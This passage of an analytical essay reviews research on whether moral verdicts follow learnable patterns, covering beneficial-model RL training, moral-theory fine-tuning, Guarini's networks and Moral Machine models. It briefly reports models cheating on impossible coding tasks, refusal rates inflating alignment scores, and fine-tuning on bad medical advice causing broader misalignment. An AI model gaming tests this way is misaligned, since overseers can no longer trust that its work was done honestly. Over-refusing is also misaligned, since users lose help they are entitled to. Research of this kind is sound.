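Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI addressed the same worry more directly in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The researchers replaced 5 per cent of a standard training mixture with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of alignment and benefit than a model given the same amount of standard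 training.

The new model's refusal rate on alignment evaluations rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent, so refusal contributed to its gains. But among answers where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another control, training on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness brought no significant improvement, so the gains depended on what the training rewarded.

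In the version closest to emergent misalignment, the 5 per cent consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and 14 of the gains were statistically significant. For example, its score for avoiding cheating on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The refusal and helpfulness controls used the model trained on many subjects, so they support this result only indirectly.

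Much of this spread is across subjects rather than kinds of wrongdoing. An assistant that learns to admit uncertainty about a diagnosis, and then also admits that its code doesn't work, has applied one virtue, honesty, to two subjects. A model that was trained only to be honest and also became less cruel would be better evidence that morality is unified.

OpenAI's own evaluations suggest that a model that does well on one kind of good behaviour is only slightly more likely to do well on another. Across the company's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between different alignment evaluations was 0.11, which is very low but above chance. One common factor accounted for 28 per cent of the variation, compared with 15 to 21 per cent in shuffled data.

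Training can also change how strongly one kind of wrong is connected to others. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one that had received the beneficial training and one from before reinforcement learning. Their scores on a health evaluation fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35, but on a test of general misalignment the first model's score fell by only 0.08 and the second's by 0.36. The models differed in more than the beneficial training, so we can't tell what protected the first one. But a model can evidently become bad at medicine without becoming much worse in general, even when Soligo and colleagues' penalty isn't used.

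#### Whether a moral outlook spreads too

Del Pinal and colleagues also tested whether their models had learned anything specific to each constitution. They asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements associated with utilitarianism (a form of consequentialism), deontology, virtue ethics or deference to authority. A model can't produce the right pattern of answers by refusing, since agreeing with one theory often means disagreeing with another.

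After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model agreed with the utilitarian position on 84 per cent of the relevant statements, up from 61 per cent before safety training. Its agreement with deontology fell from 63 to 32 per cent. The deontological model moved the other way, to 96 per cent for deontology and 35 per cent for utilitarianism. The researchers summarise such changes by subtracting the average change on the other three outlooks from the change on the model's own. For the consequentialist model this is

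23 − (−31 − 17 − 18.3)/3 ≈ 45 percentage points

The corresponding figure is 44 for the deontological model, 8 for the subordinate constitution, and 9 for virtue ethics, where the original model already agreed with 93 per cent of the statements and had little room to change. The broadly trained subordinate model endorsed deference less often than before, mostly because it hedged.

A few hundred answers about harassment produced these substantial effects, which show that the models learned more than a general "be good" lesson. But the revised answers contain reasons as well as refusals, and the reasons use the constitution's vocabulary. The deontological model explained its agreement with one statement by saying that each person has "inviolable moral standing", a phrase from its constitution. A model that has learned to talk about duties will probably endorse statements about duties, but it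 may not judge a new case as a deontologist would.

### Training a model on a moral theory

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained models to make the choices that a given moral theory recommends. They used dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and its choices became the labels. In the soldier dilemma, it chose to kill the soldier as a utilitarian but not as a deontologist or a virtue ethicist.

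They kept the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, using 119 for training and 50 for testing. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each theory with reinforcement learning. A choice that matched the theory earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 1, with up to 2 extra points for using the theory's characteristic words. The test prompts asked for a decision without mentioning any theory.

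On the test dilemmas, the score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the score for deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657. The score for virtue ethics started at 0.586 and did not improve with training.

These scores are not percentages of correct choices. For each theory f, An and Du first calculate s_f, roughly the share of dilemmas in which the model chooses as the theory recommends. They then convert the three shares into scores that add up to 1:

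score_f = exp(s_f/τ) / Σ exp(s_g/τ)

where the sum runs over all three theories g, and a smaller τ exaggerates the differences between them. After utilitarian training, the scores for utilitarianism and deontology were 0.964 and 0.014, so the underlying shares differed by τ × ln(0.964/0.014), or about 4.2τ. With τ = 0.2 that would be a gap of 85 percentage points, but with τ = 0.1 it would be only 42. The model clearly moved towards utilitarian choices, but the gain of 0.757 doesn't tell us how far.

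An and Du also report the best result from any point in training, chosen using the same 50 test dilemmas. This makes the deontological model in particular look better, since it peaked halfway through training and then declined. The test dilemmas come from the same collection as the training ones, so they are new cases of a familiar kind, although An and Du call them out-of-distribution because the model hadn't seen them.

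Even with these reservations, the models probably learned something general about utilitarian and deontological choices. That isn't surprising, since ordinary text often discusses both theories. Training on 119 dilemmas may only have taught the models which of several familiar ways of choosing the researchers wanted.

This kind of success can't show that rightness itself has a pattern. Claude produced the labels by applying a short description of utilitarianism, so they followed a pattern whether or not utilitarianism is true. A particularist can agree that a model could learn to apply the theory and still hold that it gives the wrong answer in endlessly varied cases. Deontology was learnable too, and it often conflicts with utilitarianism about what a person must do, so at least one of these learnable theories is wrong.

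## Whether a few non-moral features can reproduce moral verdicts

A model that learns to choose as a utilitarian would has a pattern to find, because somebody labeled its training cases by applying a short theory. People's own verdicts may not follow such a pattern. The most direct way to look for one is to describe each case by a few non-moral features, fit a simple formula to the verdicts, and check how much better a large, flexible model predicts them.

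### How to read the gap

Suppose Ana's friend has had bad news. We record whether Ana stayed or left and whether the friend wanted company. A hundred people judge each of the four cases, and the table shows how many call Ana's behaviour wrong.

| | Friend wanted company | Friend wanted to be alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ana stayed | 10 | 70 |
| Ana left | 80 | 10 |

If the four cases are equally common, the best possible predictor gives the majority verdict in each case. It matches individual people's verdicts 90, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time, or 82.5 per cent on average. The remaining errors come from people disagreeing with one another. A predictor that calls everything acceptable matches 57.5 per cent of verdicts.

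A simple formula gives each feature a fixed weight and classifies an act as wrong if the total passes a threshold. It can't get all four cases right, because staying counts in Ana's favour in one column and against her in the other. At best it gets three right and scores 72.5 per cent. A flexible model can learn all four and reach the ceiling of 82.5 per cent. The ten-point gap shows that the features interact, but not that the verdicts lack a pattern. If we add the feature "Ana did what her friend wanted", the formula needs only that feature to reach the ceiling.

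A small gap between the formula and the flexible model can also mislead. If we hadn't recorded what the friend wanted, the data would show 40 per cent of people calling staying wrong and 45 per cent calling leaving wrong. Both models would then predict "acceptable" every time and score 57.5 per cent, leaving no gap even though the features omit the fact that decides the verdict. We therefore need to compare both scores with the ceiling as well as with each other.

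### Guarini's networks for killing and letting die

Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion that neural networks could learn to classify moral cases without principles. Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, concluded that classifying cases without principles might be possible, but that reclassifying them without principles was more problematic. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes the first network, which Guarini trained on 22 cases, such as "Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved" (permissible). It did fairly well on 38 others, but it could become biased towards one sex if the training cases for Jack and Jill didn't match.

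*Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini 2013) and a companion article describe a later version in more detail. In each case Jack or Jill either kills the other or lets the other die, usually with a motive or a consequence drawn from a list of 14. Guarini encoded each phrase as eight numbers, trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. The training verdicts allowed letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, but not killing someone for the same reason.

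Guarini then checked what individual phrases contributed. The network classed "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence given, as impermissible, though it had never been trained on that case. It classed a case as permissible when a meaningless phrase replaced the verb and the consequence was freedom from a burden. Guarini concludes that killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts in its favour, even when both are present. On this account, a feature always counts in the same direction, but how much it counts can vary.

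These outputs fit an even simpler rule. Killing scores −3, letting die −1 and freedom from a burden +2, and an act is permissible if its total is above zero. Killing to escape a burden gets −1, letting die to escape one gets +1, killing alone gets −3 and the case with the meaningless verb gets +2. All four verdicts match the network's.

Guarini's reason for letting the weights vary comes from the network's internal activations. In one case, Jill kills Jack to be free of a burden that would have kept her in bed for nine months. The network classed this as impermissible, but its activations were closer to those for permissible cases. Guarini suggests that something similar may happen when an analogy changes a person's mind about abortion. The finding depends on a measure that divides distance by how spread out a group is, so a case 4 units from a group with a spread of 2 counts as closer than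 a case 3 units from a group with a spread of 1. Guarini accepts that another measure might give a different result.

The experiments show that a network can learn verdicts in a way that does not support Dancy's holism. They are weaker evidence about morality, because Guarini chose the training verdicts and the list of phrases. The test cases only combined familiar phrases in new ways. The network would have represented a new motive as eight arbitrary numbers, which carry no information about whether the motive is good. The experiments therefore did not test considerations that nobody has listed in advance, which interest particularists most.

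### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine provides verdicts from the public on a much larger scale. On this website, people from more than two hundred countries made about forty million decisions about whom a self-driving car should kill when it couldn't avoid killing someone. The dilemmas combined twenty types of character, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs, and varied whether the car had to swerve and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

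Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed about 15 million choices between two groups of pedestrians. Their basic model gives each group a value:

value of a side = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

Here lᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side and uᵢ is the value of one such character. Each f is 1 if its principle applies to the side and 0 otherwise, and λ is that principle's weight. One principle penalises a side if saving it requires the car to swerve, and the other penalises a side if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. The probability of saving the left side is e^(left value) / (e^(left value) + e^(right value)). The model has 22 adjustable numbers, compared with more than 3,000 in the neural network the researchers trained on the same choices.

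| Model | Choices predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Two principles only | 63.0 |
| Character values only | 71.9 |
| Both | 75.6 |
| Both, plus six contrasts such as young against old | 76.0 |
| Final model, with more contrasts and combinations of up to three features | 76.8 |
| Neural network | 76.8 |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4 |

If guessing scores 50 per cent, the 22-number model achieves about 96 per cent of the network's improvement over chance (25.6 of 26.8 points). The final model matches the network's score.

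The ceiling of 80.4 is probably too high, because it comes from scoring each dilemma's most common answer against the same responses used to find that answer. Suppose the public is evenly split on a dilemma and only two people answer it. Half the time they agree and the most common answer matches both, and otherwise it matches one of them. The measured ceiling would then average 75 per cent, although nobody could predict the next person's answer correctly more than half the time. The final model may therefore be closer to the real ceiling than the table suggests.

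#### Finding the missing terms

To improve the basic model, Agrawal and colleagues looked at where it disagreed with the network, instead of where it disagreed with people's recorded choices. If f is the true pattern, g is the simple model and y is a recorded choice with random noise of variance σ², then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

so the largest errors against the data may be mostly noise. In one dilemma, 99.4 per cent of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 per cent killed the people. The network predicted 17 per cent for the odd one, which suggests that its data were faulty. With enough training data, the network's own errors become smaller than the noise, and it is then a better guide to what the simple model lacks.

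The network's predictions revealed an error in the model's handling of dilemmas where a car can save a person who is crossing illegally only by swerving into an animal that is crossing legally. If the model scores the person 1.5 points above the animal but subtracts one point for swerving and one for crossing illegally, it wrongly predicts that people will save the animal. The researchers added a principle that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals.

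They then had to make an exception for criminals. In a follow-up experiment, participants saved criminals over dogs 11 to 28 per cent less often than they saved other people over dogs. In another, people mostly penalised children less for crossing illegally when no adult was with them. Guarini calls a feature that weakens another's contribution an *attenuator*, and being a child seems to attenuate the penalty for crossing illegally. Particularists emphasise this kind of context-dependence, yet the researchers could write it into the formula.

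Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automated the procedure in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*. They replaced the network with Centaur, the model fine-tuned on responses from psychology experiments, and used a language model to propose the revisions. The resulting formulas predicted people's choices about as well as the noise in the data allowed. The task, choosing between options with several attributes, did not involve morality, so it could serve as a model for a non-moral control.

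#### Weights for people, countries and language models

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a network with 104,000 parameters on a different part of the Moral Machine data. It predicted 77.1 per cent of choices on held-out dilemmas. They then gave each type of character a single weight, based on the network's choices between pairs of characters. Adding up these weights reproduced 92.1 per cent of the network's decisions, compared with 77.7 per cent for always picking the same side, so one number per character type captures most of what the network learned.

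That list includes prejudice. Adding a homeless person to a group made the network 4 percentage points less likely to save the group, while adding a pregnant woman made it 12 points more likely to do so. A formula can predict people's choices very well even if it uses considerations that few people would defend as reasons. Its success is therefore evidence of a pattern in people's reactions, not of what makes a choice right.

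Researchers have fitted similar numbers to language models' own choices. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) estimates the average effect of nine attributes on these choices, including age, sex, social status and number of characters. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with 10,000 scenarios and measures how far each model's nine numbers are from people's.

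These averages describe a model's tendencies but don't show what share of its verdicts nine numbers could reproduce. They can be calculated for any chooser, even one whose choices follow no compact rule. Suppose a model is 40 percentage points more likely to save the young than the old when the young cross legally, and 40 points less likely when they cross illegally. If the two situations are equally common, the average effect of age is zero, although age matters in every case.

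*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits 24 weights to each country's choices, then simulates how the countries would decide random new dilemmas. Each simulated country always picks the outcome with the higher weighted total. This simplification is reasonable for studying how to combine countries' preferences, but the simulated verdicts follow a compact formula because the researchers used one to generate them.

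### Features extracted by language models

Moral Machine dilemmas come with their features already listed. For cases described in ordinary language, the features have to be extracted, which language models can now do cheaply. In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) propose using a language model to pick out the morally relevant features and an explicit model of human judgment to predict the verdict from them.

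Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind, COMETH, in *Morality is Contextual*. They wrote 300 short scenarios about six kinds of act, including euthanasia, stealing and lying out of self-interest. Each of the 101 participants judged a sixth of the scenarios, choosing blame, support or neutral. COMETH works in three steps for each kind of act.

1. An algorithm groups scenarios that drew a similar mix of verdicts.
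2. A language model lists "non-evaluative" features that the scenarios in one group share and those in other groups lack, such as explicit consent.
3. A formula learns a weight for each feature and uses the weights to assign a scenario to a group. The group's most common verdict is the prediction.

COMETH matched the majority verdict about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent when the same language models gave verdicts directly. This comparison favours COMETH, because only COMETH learned from the participants' verdicts. Guessing among the three possible verdicts would score about 33 per cent, so the 30 per cent probably reflects poor prompts or weak models. A better comparison would be with a flexible model trained on the same verdicts.

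Even a much higher score for COMETH would be weak evidence that moral verdicts share one structure, because the system learns separate features and weights for each of the six kinds of act, and the resulting formulas could have nothing in common. To test for a shared structure, Morlat and colleagues could fit one set of weights to five kinds of act and apply it to the sixth.

### Short lists of principles

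Instead of weighting features, a researcher can try to compress verdicts into principles written in plain language. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) introduced a method for doing this with preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. A language model suggests principles that would explain the choices. The method then groups similar suggestions, keeps one from each group and discards those that predict the choices poorly. The paper measures success by how often a language model that follows the remaining principles makes the same choices as the original annotators.

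Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested the method on three collections of chat preferences, using lists of up to 30 principles. These preferences are about answers and have only some ethical content, so the results are indirect evidence about moral verdicts.

| How the principles are applied | Original principles (%) | Refined principles (%) |
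|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the whole list and decides | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Each principle casts a vote and the majority wins | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| How often the two methods agree | 73.4 | 78.4 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the principles account for a modest part of the preferences. We can't tell whether 65 per cent is close to the highest achievable score without knowing how consistently people choose between such answers.

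The disagreement between the two methods matters more for particularism. Clifford and colleagues point out that a list of principles isn't a decision rule, because it doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict. If one principle favours the more honest answer and another the kinder one, the language model has to settle the conflict with a judgment that isn't on the list. A particularist would say that this judgment is the part of morality that principles leave out. The majority vote doesn't use this judgment, but with refined principles it did almost as well, which suggests that the judgment added little on average.

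Language models also differed in how they interpreted the same principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for repeated runs of one model. The wording of a principle therefore doesn't fully determine how it applies.

### Features that already contain a verdict

A formula that predicts moral verdicts is evidence of a descriptive pattern only if its features are descriptive. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* gives the example of defining "murder" as "wrongful killing". Even particularists can then accept that murder is always wrong, because the principle is trivial. Similarly, a model whose only feature is "harmed someone who didn't deserve it" might predict verdicts almost perfectly if whoever applied the feature first decided whether the act was wrong.

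Some features are harder to classify. "Innocent" is descriptive if it means that a court has not convicted the person, but probably evaluative if it means that the person has done nothing to deserve being killed. Guarini's phrases include "to defend the innocent" and "the lives of many innocents are saved". The network receives only numbers, so whoever encodes the case has to work out who is innocent beforehand.

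Language models may introduce verdicts in the same way. When Kwon and colleagues have a model extract "morally relevant" features, choosing those features takes moral judgment. COMETH's features are supposed to be non-evaluative, but one of Morlat and colleagues' examples raises doubts. For the scenario "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night", the extracted features include "Armed attacker", although the scenario doesn't say that the stranger was armed or attacking. Most participants supported the farmer, and an armed attacker would help to justify that verdict, so the added feature makes it easier to predict.

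Comparing how people with opposite moral views apply a feature can sometimes show whether the feature depends on moral judgment. Suppose supporters and opponents of euthanasia read the same 100 cases. Both groups find a written request in the same 50, but supporters find harm in 20 and opponents in 80. "Written request" then passes this check, while "harm" seems to depend on the reader's verdict. The check would miss evaluations that both groups share, so passing it doesn't prove that a feature is purely descriptive.

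### Cases built from the designers' features

The Moral Machine mostly avoids this problem. Whether a character is a dog, a child or a man is not a moral question, and "crossing illegally" refers to a breach of traffic law. But its cases are far narrower than ordinary moral life. The 42 inputs to Agrawal and colleagues' network specify a dilemma completely, so any consistent difference in people's choices between dilemmas must depend on those 42 numbers. Participants are never told, for example, that one of the pedestrians broke a promise or that the driver had agreed to take the risk.

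The design also influenced which terms the researchers found. Six contrasts, including humans against animals and young against old, improved the model, but Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the Moral Machine's designers had used these same contrasts to construct the dilemmas. The researchers rediscovered the two named here by examining where the basic model disagreed with the network. This shows that people respond to these contrasts, but not that they would be the important ones in cases nobody had designed.

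Still, the gap between the simple model and the network could have been larger. People could have valued a doctor highly beside a child and not at all beside a dog, with a different exception for every combination. There are more than 11,000 possible three-way combinations of the features, yet the simple model, with fixed values and two penalties, came within 1.2 points of the network. Within this narrow set of cases, extreme holism poorly describes how people choose.

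### What open-ended cases would require

A fairer test would use cases that weren't written to vary chosen features, such as posts on Reddit's moral forums. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) studies moral problems from daily life, and *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas* uses forum threads because philosophers' thought experiments often lack the complexity of real life. The narrators still choose which facts to mention, but they aren't trying to make a formula work.

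The researchers would have to fix the list of features before looking at the test verdicts, and the people or models applying it should not see those verdicts either. They should include a fact only if the post states or clearly implies it, which would exclude the farmer's armed attacker. The flexible model should read the full posts, not just the extracted features. Otherwise, both models could miss the same decisive fact, as in Ana's case, and appear to agree. To estimate the ceiling, the researchers could check how well the verdicts of half of a post's readers predict those of the other half.

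Researchers would also need to report how many features the formula uses as the range of cases grows. Suppose 30 features chosen on disputes between flatmates bring the formula within two points of the flexible model's accuracy. If the same 30 do nearly as well on disputes about weddings, work and inheritance, the verdicts share a pattern across those subjects. If each new subject needs 30 more, even an accurate formula is just a growing list. The reasons people give on such forums draw on many values, so even a successful formula may be long. Running the same procedure on a non-moral judgment, such as which situations are dangerous, would show whether that length is peculiar to morality.
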